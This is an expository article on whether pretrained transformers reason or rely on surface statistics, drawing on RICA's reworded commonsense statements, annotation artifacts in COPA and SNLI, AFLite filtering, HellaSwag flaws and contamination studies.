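# Whether pretrained transformers reason or match patterns: the evidence from reworded commonsense problems

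## What the question means and which models it concerns

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Most well-known language models since 2018 are pretrained transformers, which are neural networks with a design called the transformer that developers first train to predict words in very large amounts of text. These models score well on tests of everyday inference, but researchers disagree about whether they work out the answers from the situations described or rely on which words tend to occur together.

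*RICA* (Zhou, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of sentences such as "A is lighter than B, so A floats more easily than B." Testers hide the word "more" and have the model choose between "more" and "less". One version is about a "prindag" and a "fluberg", names invented so that the model cannot answer from remembered facts about real objects.

If the model correctly picks "more", that single answer could have any of three explanations. The model may have combined the premise with a general relation between weight and floating. It may have guessed, with a one-in-two chance of being right. Or it may favour "more" in any sentence. Zhou and colleagues found that the positive words among their answers, such as "more" and "easier", were about five times as frequent as their opposites in Google's word counts for books.

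### How the models learn from text

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention recomputes every token's list as a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, so the numbers for "floats" can depend on which things the premise compares. The model uses the final lists to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

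Masked language models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The training procedure, described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), selects 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at every selected position. The procedure does not mask every selected token because the mask symbol does not appear in the later training for particular tasks, and a model that had only made predictions at that symbol would be poorly prepared. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the source.

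Left-to-right language models, such as GPT-2 and most later large models, predict each next token from the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens, training lowers the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Masked training uses the same penalty but counts only the selected positions. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats left-to-right prediction as a special case of masking, in which everything to the right of the current position is hidden.

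Neither objective includes a term for truth or sound inference. A model can lower its penalty by working out what follows from a premise or by expecting common words, so we cannot tell from the training method which of the two it has learned.

Testers also score the two kinds of model differently on the floating test. BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap, so testers compare the probabilities it assigns to "more" and "less" there. GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it, so Zhou and colleagues multiplied those predicted probabilities to get the probability of the complete sentence, once with "more" and once with "less". They took the likelier sentence as the model's answer.

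A result for masked models may not hold for left-to-right models, even when both are trained on the same data. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) trained pairs of masked and left-to-right models with the same recipe. The masked models were strong at classifying and retrieving texts, while the left-to-right models were strong at generating them. Training the models further with the opposite objective did not easily remove the difference. Masked training is now also used in a newer type of text generator, the masked diffusion model. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes it, this training hides anything from none to all of a text, whereas BERT's hides a fixed share.

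### Zero-shot testing and fine-tuning

In zero-shot testing, the model gets no training on examples of the task. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT by adding one output layer and adjusting all the parameters together, which took at most an hour per task on a single specialised processor. In few-shot testing, the tester puts some examples, often 10 to 100, into the input text and leaves the parameters unchanged.

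*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, warned that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples can pick up accidental regularities in them, so a human-level score may exaggerate its real ability. Such a regularity, or shortcut, predicts the right answer on this test but fails when the test changes. According to the paper, zero-shot testing avoids the problem unless the regularity runs through the pretraining text as a whole. The frequency of "more" is one such regularity.

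Zero-shot failure is also ambiguous, because a model may fail at the task's format rather than at the inference. Brown and colleagues pointed out that even people can find a task's format unclear without an example.

### Base, instruction-trained and reasoning models

Pretraining by itself produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token of a web page, which is a different goal from doing what a user asks. At OpenAI, they first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that contractors had written to prompts. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the language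 model favour outputs that the second model rated highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion, but this comparison measured helpfulness and did not test whether either model makes inferences.

A reasoning model learns during training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek began with a base model and sampled 16 attempts at each question. Automatic rules rewarded attempts based on their final answer and format, not the content of their steps. Training then made attempts with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, according to their distance from the average in standard deviations. During this training, the first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American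 school mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1 itself went through further stages, which included examples of readable reasoning.

Developers can turn one base model into both types. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model that the Allen Institute for AI developed into an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes a reasoning trace first.

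Whether the base or instruction-trained version of a model does better can depend on how it is tested. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) gave both versions of Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". When they compared the probabilities of the two sentences, the base version favoured the more plausible one in 82% of pairs and the instruction-trained version in 73%. When they asked in words which sentence was more plausible, the base version chose correctly in 63% of pairs and the instruction-trained version in 84%.

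Results also differ between reasoning models and direct-answering models from the same series. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares the two on questions about what other people believe or intend. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse in every pairing on a second, and worse in most pairings on a third. So a weakness in BERT or a base model from 2020 is not, by itself, evidence about a reasoning model from 2026.

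### Inferences that are likely but not certain

Commonsense inference means drawing a conclusion from a situation and everyday knowledge the text leaves unstated. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (Zhang, Duh and colleagues, 2016) stressed that such conclusions are likely but not certain, and graded them on a five-point scale. If Sam bought a new clock, it is very likely that the clock runs. If Dave found an axe in his garage, it is likely (one step down the scale) that a car is parked there. If some friends went swimming in the ocean, it is impossible that the ocean is carbonated.

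Sam's clock may have arrived broken, and anyone who learned this would withdraw the conclusion. Logicians call this kind of inference defeasible. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) distinguishes deductive inference, which gives valid conclusions, from defeasible inference, which gives only probable conclusions that further information can strengthen, weaken or rebut. The floating rule is also defeasible. A steel nail is lighter than a log, but the nail sinks and the log floats because floating depends on density. "More" is the better answer about a prindag only because we aren't told what a prindag is made of.

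A model can also have the relevant facts and still fail to draw the inference. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on BERT, cites an experiment in which BERT's predictions reflected that houses are big and that people can walk into them, yet the model failed to infer that houses are bigger than people. Models have improved a great deal since. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked people and 46 language models to choose the likelier completion of short everyday scenarios. People chose correctly 71% of the time, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. As with the floating example, these scores alone don't show how the models arrived at their answers.

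### What each hypothesis predicts

The first hypothesis is that the model applies a rule, meaning the general commonsense relation behind the test item. If so, its answers should fit the rule wherever it applies, however the item is worded. The second is that the model relies on surface statistics, meaning patterns in how words and constructions occur together. The model can use these patterns without working out what the sentence says, so its answers should depend on the wording.

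The second hypothesis has to be this narrow to be testable. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a transformer as a mapping from text to next-token probabilities, and its reasoning-like output as the product of statistical regularities, with no guarantee of logical consistency. A model that answered every wording of a problem correctly would fit that description as well as one that failed half of them.

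Three wordings of the floating rule show where the predictions differ. The table includes two simple surface habits. One is always picking the more common word. The other is linking "lighter" and "floats" with "more", and "lighter" and "sinks" with "less", while ignoring who is lighter than whom.

| Wording | Applies the rule (correct) | Picks the commoner word | Follows word associations |
|---|---|---|---|
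| A is lighter than B, so A floats ___ easily than B. | more | more | more |
| B is lighter than A, so A floats ___ easily than B. | less | more | more |
| A is lighter than B, so A sinks ___ easily than B. | less | more | less |

The rule that the lighter thing floats better applies to every line, but applying it consistently means filling in different words. A model that relies on word association gets two of the three lines right, which would look like modest skill in an average score. It fails on the second line because that sentence contains the same words as the first in a different order. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

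Rewording can change a problem's content as well as its grammar. In one scenario from Studdiford and Lupyan, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. In another, a painting replaces Chicago. Turning around moves neither Chicago nor the painting, so the two problems should be equally easy for a model that applies this rule. The Chicago problem may be easier for a model that matches patterns, because city names, unlike paintings, usually appear with compass directions.

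Both hypotheses are simplifications, and a real model may partly reason and partly match patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan examined the internal units of language models and found some that responded to the abstract structure of a scenario and others that responded to its particular content.

Researchers already use the two predictions to argue for opposite conclusions. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two instruction-trained models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 percentage points on school science questions after rewording, which the paper takes as a sign that the original scores may partly reflect memorised items or surface patterns. The paper leaves more faithful paraphrasing to future work, so some of the loss may come from rewordings that changed the question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026)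 argues that reasoning models show genuine reasoning, because on reworded problems at least one of ten attempts was typically right more than 70% of the time, even without a fresh reasoning trace. But allowing ten attempts makes the test lenient. If attempts are independent, a model that is right on only one in nine of them will succeed at least once in ten about 70% of the time, yet it would seldom answer two wordings in a row correctly.

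## How word statistics can earn a high commonsense score

A model can answer a commonsense question correctly without making the inference the question is meant to test. The words of the right answer may often appear near the words of the question in text. The wrong options may contain patterns that give them away, left by the people or programs that wrote them. The model may also be able to guess the answer from only part of the item, or the whole item may have been in its training data. Researchers have studied these possibilities mainly by removing part of each item and measuring how much the score drops.

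### Words that occur together

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) is a 1,000-item test from 2011. Each item gives a premise and two options, and the model must choose the more likely cause or effect. For the premise "The man broke his toe", the options are "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot". A program could choose the hammer without using the fact that a dropped hammer can break a toe, as long as "hammer" and "toe" appear together in enough texts.

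Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this kind of association. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if each occurred independently of the other:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose that, out of 10,000 short stories, "toe" appears in 100, "hammer" in 200 and "sock" in 400. By chance alone, "toe" would share 2 stories with "hammer" and 4 with "sock". If it actually shares 10 with "hammer" and 12 with "sock", the PMI is $\log_2(10/2) \approx 2.3$ for "hammer" and $\log_2(12/4) \approx 1.6$ for "sock". The program chooses the hammer, even though "sock" shares more stories with "toe", because PMI corrects for "sock" being more common. If the program compares only content words, it also chooses the hammer when the premise is "The man did not break his toe".

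Word-counting programs were the main approach to COPA before neural networks. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba et al., 2019) lists a score of 65.4% for an early one and 71.4% for the best later one. Guessing would score 50%. In the paper's own runs, BERT (2018) scored 76.5% after fine-tuning, only five points above the best word-counting program. RoBERTa (2019), a version of BERT with more training, scored 87.7%.

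RoBERTa can also do well on COPA when word order is no help. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) describes a test that randomly shuffled the words inside each option, and RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time. But most people could probably also connect a broken toe with "foot his on hammer a dropped he", so the result is better evidence that COPA questions seldom depend on grammar than that RoBERTa ignores grammar.

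### Traces left by the writers

Much of the evidence on the traces that writers leave in a dataset comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, a 2015 dataset of more than 550,000 pairs, online workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each one.

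One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote an entailed hypothesis that there are "at least three people" on the dock, a neutral one that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and a contradictory one that she is "not taking money" for them. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that workers often did the same, making a detail vaguer for entailment, adding a purpose for neutral and adding a negation for contradiction. Some habits may have come from the instructions, whose sample entailment turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". "Outdoors" and "animal" were later among the words most strongly associated with entailment.

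To measure how much such habits reveal about the correct label, the researchers used a partial-input baseline, a model trained and tested on only part of each item. Theirs was a simple classifier that used the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, without the premise. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 54%, compared with 35%.

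Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a small neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and it reached 69% on SNLI. The researchers also listed words that predicted a label. All 52 uses of "Nobody" they counted were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping". With three equally common labels, the PMI between "Nobody" and contradiction is $\log_2(1/\tfrac{1}{3}) \approx 1.6$, the highest value possible. A worker in a hurry can use "sleeping" to contradict almost any caption about an activity.

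The size of the problem varied widely between datasets. Zhang and colleagues had graded commonsense pairs with program-generated hypotheses on a five-point scale. On these pairs, the network scored 63%, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 57%. On a set of pronoun problems, the network did no better than chance.

Poliak and colleagues point out that a correct answer given without the premise can reflect knowledge of the world, even if the network hasn't made the inference from premise to hypothesis that the task is meant to test. On one dataset, for example, the network correctly rejected the hypothesis that a campaign was sentient and accepted that some experts were.

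Models can also score well on some tests of everyday reasoning by looking only at the answer options. In the Story Cloze test, a model reads four sentences of a story and picks one of two endings. Poliak and colleagues cite a 2017 classifier that set a record on this test by comparing the writing style of the endings and ignoring the story. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reports that the large version of RoBERTa scored 85.4% on a commonsense explanation task when it saw only the three options, and that the most useful clue was the word "not".

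### COPA without its premises

Kavumba and colleagues looked for clues like these in COPA. The word "a" appeared in only one of the two options in 106 of the 500 training items, and that option was correct 57.5% of the time. When "the" appeared in only one option, that option was wrong 61% of the time. Each clue is weak, but a model can combine many of them. RoBERTa, trained on the options alone, chose the correct option in 59.6% of test items.

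The researchers then split the test set into 190 "easy" items, which the options-only model got right in all three of its training runs, and 310 "hard" ones. BERT, trained normally with the premises, scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the hard ones, while RoBERTa scored 91.6% and 85.3%. BERT beat the best word-counting program by 8.6 points on the easy items but by only 2.9 on the hard ones.

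A gap like this suggests that a model uses the clues, but the easy items might be easier for other reasons. To separate the two explanations, the researchers removed the clues from the training data. For each training item, they wrote a second premise that made the other option correct. One original item asks why a woman hummed to herself, and the answer is that she was in a good mood, not that she was nervous. The new item asks why she trembled, so the answer is that she was nervous. In the resulting set, Balanced COPA, every option is right once and wrong once, so a model cannot find the answer from the wording of the options alone.

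| Model and training set | Easy test items | Hard test items | All test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original COPA (500 items) | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT, half of Balanced COPA (500) | 76.8% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| BERT, Balanced COPA (1,000) | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, original COPA (500) | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, half of Balanced COPA (500) | 87.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa, Balanced COPA (1,000) | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

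BERT's advantage on the easy items almost disappeared, so it had been using the clues. Yet its overall score fell by only two points, so it scored nearly as well without them. Balanced COPA is twice as large as the original, so the rows with 500 items compare equal amounts of training data. In those rows, the gap shrank mainly because BERT got worse on the easy items, and its small gain on the hard ones was within the variation between runs. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa doesn't appear to rely on the clues. However, its six-point gap on the original data suggests that it used them a little.

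### Filtering out the items that are too easy

Writing a second premise for each item takes a lot of work and removes only clues in the options. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, an algorithm that deletes items whose answers simple classifiers predict too easily, so nobody has to identify the clues.

WinoGrande is modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems written by experts. In a typical problem, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it's too large", and the solver must decide what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. Since the two sentences, called twins, are otherwise identical, word associations should be little help, although one analysis found that 13.5% of the original problems could still be solved that way.

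For WinoGrande, online workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of twins. Three other workers checked each question and rejected any that they could answer from the words next to the pronoun. "Because it was going so fast", for example, gives away the answer when the options are a race car and a school bus. About 53,000 questions passed, and the researchers then ran AFLite:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded these, and used the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text.
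2. They trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted numbers, to predict the answers from the embeddings of 10,000 randomly chosen questions. It then predicted the answers to the rest. They did this 64 times with different random choices.
3. They gave each question a score, which was the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. They deleted the 500 questions with the highest scores, ignoring any that scored below 0.75.
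5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 on the remaining questions, and stopped when a round deleted fewer than 500 or when fewer than 10,000 were left.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers would answer any given question, and the question could be deleted if about 38 or more got it right. The final test and its filtered training set together contain 12,282 questions.

The researchers also tried deleting twins based on the PMI between their words and the answers, but this left the embeddings for the two answers almost as easy to tell apart as before. AFLite made them nearly indistinguishable. One question it deleted was about a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". No single word reveals the answer, but a model can match the positive "exciting" with the positive "loved".

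After filtering, RoBERTa could no longer beat chance using only the words around the blank that replaces the pronoun. It scored 79.1% when given the full sentences, while people scored 94%.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives the theory behind AFLite. The ideal filter would find the subset of a dataset, of a given minimum size, on which such classifiers do worst when tested on items they haven't trained on. There are too many subsets to try, so AFLite approximates this by repeatedly deleting the most predictable items. The researchers tested it on artificial data in which they had planted a false clue in 75% of the points. AFLite removed most of the points with the clue, and the real pattern remained learnable. They also trained RoBERTa on a filtered version of SNLI and tested it on sentences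 designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap. Filtering raised its score on one type of these sentences from 28% to 46%.

But AFLite can find only patterns that a linear classifier can detect in the chosen embeddings. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI using embeddings from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6% when they used RoBERTa's own embeddings. Even after the stronger filter, a model that saw only the hypotheses scored 48.5%, while random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

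Deleting items can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, making it a clue to those labels. In WinoGrande, AFLite sometimes deleted one twin and kept the other, which removes the protection that pairs provide. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) says slightly more than half.

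More fundamentally, AFLite cannot distinguish a shortcut from an easy inference. People also use "loved" and "exciting" to work out what the monkey found exciting. The embeddings came from a model already fine-tuned on the task, so they may reflect good inferences as well as bad ones. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the method may delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons, and human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88% to 78% after filtering.

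A footnote in the WinoGrande paper provides similar evidence. RoBERTa performed at chance when fine-tuned on the 9,248 training questions that remained after filtering, but scored 74.7% when fine-tuned on 10,234 questions from the full collection. The training sets were similar in size, so the deleted questions must have contained most of what RoBERTa could learn from, whether that was shortcuts, common sense or both.

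### HellaSwag and other tests still in use

HellaSwag, a test from 2019, shows the problems that can arise when a program writes the wrong answers. According to *HellaSwag* (2019), the best models scored below 60% on its predecessor, SWAG, when it came out, but BERT soon reached 86%, close to the human score of 88%. Each HellaSwag item gives the start of a video description or a how-to article and four endings. The right ending comes from the original text, and an early GPT model wrote the others. Adversarial filtering, an earlier method similar to AFLite that needs more computation, then selected wrong endings that models of the time rated as plausible.

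Developers still report HellaSwag scores for new models. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 items in the public validation set for faults, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators. Gemini found language errors among the wrong endings of 69% of items, but in only 24% of the right endings. In 85% of items, at least one wrong ending was implausible in itself. For example, a model doesn't need to read the start of the text to reject an ending that recommends improving the colour of a car seat by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

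The researchers next removed the start of each item and asked the models to choose from the endings alone. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 (2024) fell from 92% to 70%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. In one comparison, all ten models answered the same 18% of the items correctly without the start. The length of the endings also mattered. The smallest version of Llama 3.2 (2024) scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

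The table compares these results with other tests. The first two rows come from Kavumba and colleagues and from Le Bras and colleagues, who trained a separate model on the partial items. The other rows come from Chizhov and colleagues, who gave the partial items to the same model without extra training.

| Test | Model | Score from guessing | Full item | Without premise or question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
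| COPA | RoBERTa (2019) | 50% | 87.7% | 59.6% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa (2019) | 33% | 92.6% | 72.0% |
| HellaSwag | Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| WinoGrande | Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% |

WinoGrande is the only one of these tests on which the model falls to chance. That result is weak evidence in WinoGrande's favor, because the options are just two names or nouns, which give the model almost nothing to guess from without the sentence. Because the check removes the sentence, it cannot detect associations between words within it.

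Gemma 3's 58.9% is also far below the best score on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 83.7% for the larger Gemma 2 (2024) and 87.5% for GPT-4 (2023), which was shown a few examples first. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* had already reported 91.2% for a system called UNICORN, close to the human score of 94%, but did not regard this as much progress in commonsense reasoning. Differences in model size and in how researchers posed the questions probably explain much of the gap between the two Gemma models.

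### Items the model may have seen before

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items. A model that has memorised an item can answer it even if the item contains no clue. Filtering a test before publication cannot prevent contamination, because copies may spread online afterwards.

Developers rarely disclose all their training data, so *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used the public web as a substitute. It searched for each question together with its correct answer and had GPT-5 judge whether the results contained the item itself, not just the relevant fact. It found 47% of TruthfulQA online. Across the tests examined, models tended to score higher on the items it found. In a check against human searches, 86% of the items it flagged were really online, but it missed many others, so the true share may be higher. Still, an item's presence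 online doesn't show that a particular model trained on it, and widely copied items might be easier anyway.

Contamination could explain part of the HellaSwag result, since a model might recognise the right ending without the start of the text. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because Llama 3.2 chose the same wrong ending with and without the start in about a quarter of cases, and memorising the answers would not produce repeated mistakes. This does not explain why the right choices also stayed the same. The researchers found the same pattern in models trained on openly published data, but they could not rule out contamination in models whose data is secret.

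### Whether models take the shortcuts

A model that answers correctly without the premise may be reasoning about the answer options instead of just matching words. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from science and general knowledge tests. GPT-5 answered 56% of the school science items correctly. In one item, the withheld question was what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

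But the models' written reasoning more often described other strategies, such as ruling out false statements or inferring the missing question. When a model tried to guess the missing question on the school science test, it guessed correctly in 83% of cases where its answer was right and 9% where it was wrong. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in training, although none of the guesses matched the original word for word. Written reasoning may also misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and the researchers treated it as only soft evidence.

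A crude shortcut in a test doesn't show that a model used it when given the full item. A model trained only on hypotheses has to rely on clues in them, but one trained on premises and hypotheses together can learn to use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with 600 edited items. They chose items that a partial-input model or a simple word-based classifier had answered correctly, left the sentence containing the clues unchanged, and edited the context so that a different answer became correct. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks the ox through a green field, and in the edited one, she sits on it in the Sahara.

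A RoBERTa model trained on complete items used the context, though not reliably. For seven of the eight kinds of edit, it gave the new correct answer in 75% to 90% of cases. When the edit turned a neutral item into an entailment, it was correct in only 42%.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea and applied it to ten datasets. They replaced one part of an item, such as the premise, with the same part of a randomly chosen item. A model that answered "contradiction" because of the premise should change its answer when the premise is replaced with an unrelated one. How often models changed their answers depended mainly on the dataset, and models trained on a dataset with strong clues didn't always rely on them. As GPT-3 (2020) received more worked examples, its accuracy improved, but it became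 less likely to change its answer when the researchers swapped the premise.

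## How one rule is turned into many differently worded statements

RICA's designers started from a rule, whereas most of the studies above removed or changed parts of existing tests. They wrote the rule in a simple logical notation and generated many statements from it, so all of them can be answered with the same piece of knowledge. Zhou, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Can BERT Reason?*, described a first version with 60 rules, and Zhou and colleagues presented a much larger one at a conference in November 2021.

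### From facts to rules

The notation has three predicates, which are patterns for stating a single fact:

- PROP(A, m, x) means that property m of A has the value x. For example, PROP(A, material, glass) means that A's material is glass.
- REL(A, B, n) is for relations between two things. With "parent" in place of n, it means that A is the parent of B.
- CMP(x, y) compares two values. Depending on the rule, x is either the larger or the smaller.

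The designers combined these predicates into templates with symbols from first-order logic, a standard formal language for describing things and their properties. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if the left side is true, the right side is true too". One template infers a comparison from another comparison. For the rule that smaller things fit into larger ones, it looks like this:

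$$\mathrm{PROP}(A,\mathit{size},x)\land\mathrm{PROP}(B,\mathit{size},y)\land\mathrm{CMP}(x,y)\;\rightarrow\;\mathrm{PROP}(A,\mathit{fit},u)\land\mathrm{PROP}(B,\mathit{fit},v)\land\mathrm{CMP}(u,v)$$

In words, if A is smaller than B, then A is more likely to fit into B than B is to fit into A.

RICA has five templates. Four end in a comparison like the one on the right of the arrow and differ in their premises. The fifth is about time.

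| Premise | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What A and B are made of (PROP ∧ PROP) | Which has more of some property | A is glass and B is stone, so A is more transparent. |
| How A is related to B (REL) | Which does or has more of something | A is B's priest, so A spends more time praying than B. |
| Something true of A but not of B (PROP ∧ ¬PROP) | Which has more of some property | A makes the team and B does not, so A is more skilled. |
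| Which has more of one property (PROP ∧ PROP ∧ CMP) | Which has more of another | A can concentrate better than B, so A is more effective. |
| What A is doing | What was true of A before or after | A was eating dinner, so A was probably hungry before eating dinner. |

The designers turned a template into rules by filling its slots from a table of everyday knowledge. The table for relations pairs "priest" with "prays more", "parent" with "is older" and "teacher" with "is more informed". Existing databases can supply many such entries. ConceptNet connects words and phrases through a fixed list of relations, and *ConceptNet 5.5* (2016) lists 36 core ones. One of them, CapableOf, connects a priest to praying. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) describes a database of 877,000 short texts about the causes and effects of everyday events, including people's reactions to them.

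ConceptNet often doesn't include the comparison a rule makes. For example, it records only that a priest can pray. The rule that a priest prays more than another person adds an assumption, which fails if the other person is a nun.

### One rule in 24 forms

Zhou and colleagues start with a rule such as "A is smaller than B, so A is more likely to fit into B" and use seven linguistic operators to produce seven more versions of its conclusion. Negation adds "not". The antonym operator replaces "fit into" with "contain", and the paraphrase operator replaces it with "put into". Paraphrase inversion rewords the antonym, so "contain" becomes "hold inside". The other three operators add "not" to the antonym, the paraphrase and the paraphrase inversion.

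The designers can also swap A and B in either the premise or the conclusion. Swapping them in the premise gives "B is smaller than A", and swapping them in the conclusion gives "so B is ___ likely to fit into A". The table gives the correct word for each combination.

| Operator | Conclusion before any swap | No swap | Premise swapped | Conclusion swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A is ___ likely to fit into B | more | less | less |
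| Negation | A is not ___ likely to fit into B | less | more | more |
| Antonym | A is ___ likely to contain B | less | more | more |
| Paraphrase | A is ___ likely to be put into B | more | less | less |
| Paraphrase inversion | A is ___ likely to hold B inside | less | more | more |
| Negation + antonym | A is not ___ likely to contain B | more | less | less |
| Negation + paraphrase | A is not ___ likely to be put into B | less | more | more |
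| Negation + paraphrase inversion | A is not ___ likely to hold B inside | more | less | less |

The plain paraphrase keeps the original answer. Adding "not" reverses it, and so does changing the verb to "contain" or "hold inside", or swapping the names. Two reversals cancel out, so the answer to "A is not ___ likely to contain B", which has both "not" and "contain", is "more" again. Swapping the premise as well adds a third reversal and makes the answer "less".

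Combining eight forms of the conclusion with three arrangements of the names gives 24 types of statement. A fourth arrangement, with the names swapped in both halves, would only rename A as B and B as A, which makes no difference when both names are invented.

"More" is correct in 12 of the 24 statements and "less" in the other 12, so a model that always picks the same word scores 50%. A model that ignored only the order of the names would score lower, getting the eight statements in the "no swap" column right and the other 16 wrong. If it also ignored "not", it would get 12 right. An average near 50% can therefore come from several different habits, and only the pattern of results across the 24 forms distinguishes them.

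The 24 wordings are also less varied than a reader might expect. In a complete set that Zhou and colleagues print for a rule about width, the operators change only the conclusion. Every premise is "A is wider than B" or "B is wider than A", never "B is narrower than A".

### Invented names

The designers then replaced A and B with novel entities, random strings of 3 to 12 letters such as "prindag". In the 2020 version, they filled each of 1,440 statements with ten different pairs of names, making 14,400 test items.

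If a statement compared a coin with a suitcase, a model could choose "more" without using the premise, because coins often appear in suitcases in its training text. It has no such association for the invented names "prindag" and "fluberg", so it has to get the sizes from the premise. But invented names don't remove associations between the ordinary words in the statement, such as "smaller" and "fit", which the reversals in the table are meant to detect.

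Invented names could affect a model's answers, because a transformer splits an unfamiliar string into pieces, and a piece may happen to be a meaningful word. This is one reason for using ten pairs of names. In the 2020 tests, a model's answer was the same with all ten pairs for 1,343 of the 1,440 statements. This is limited evidence that the names don't matter, because the models chose "more" over "less" in 94% of statements, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer will do so whatever the names are.

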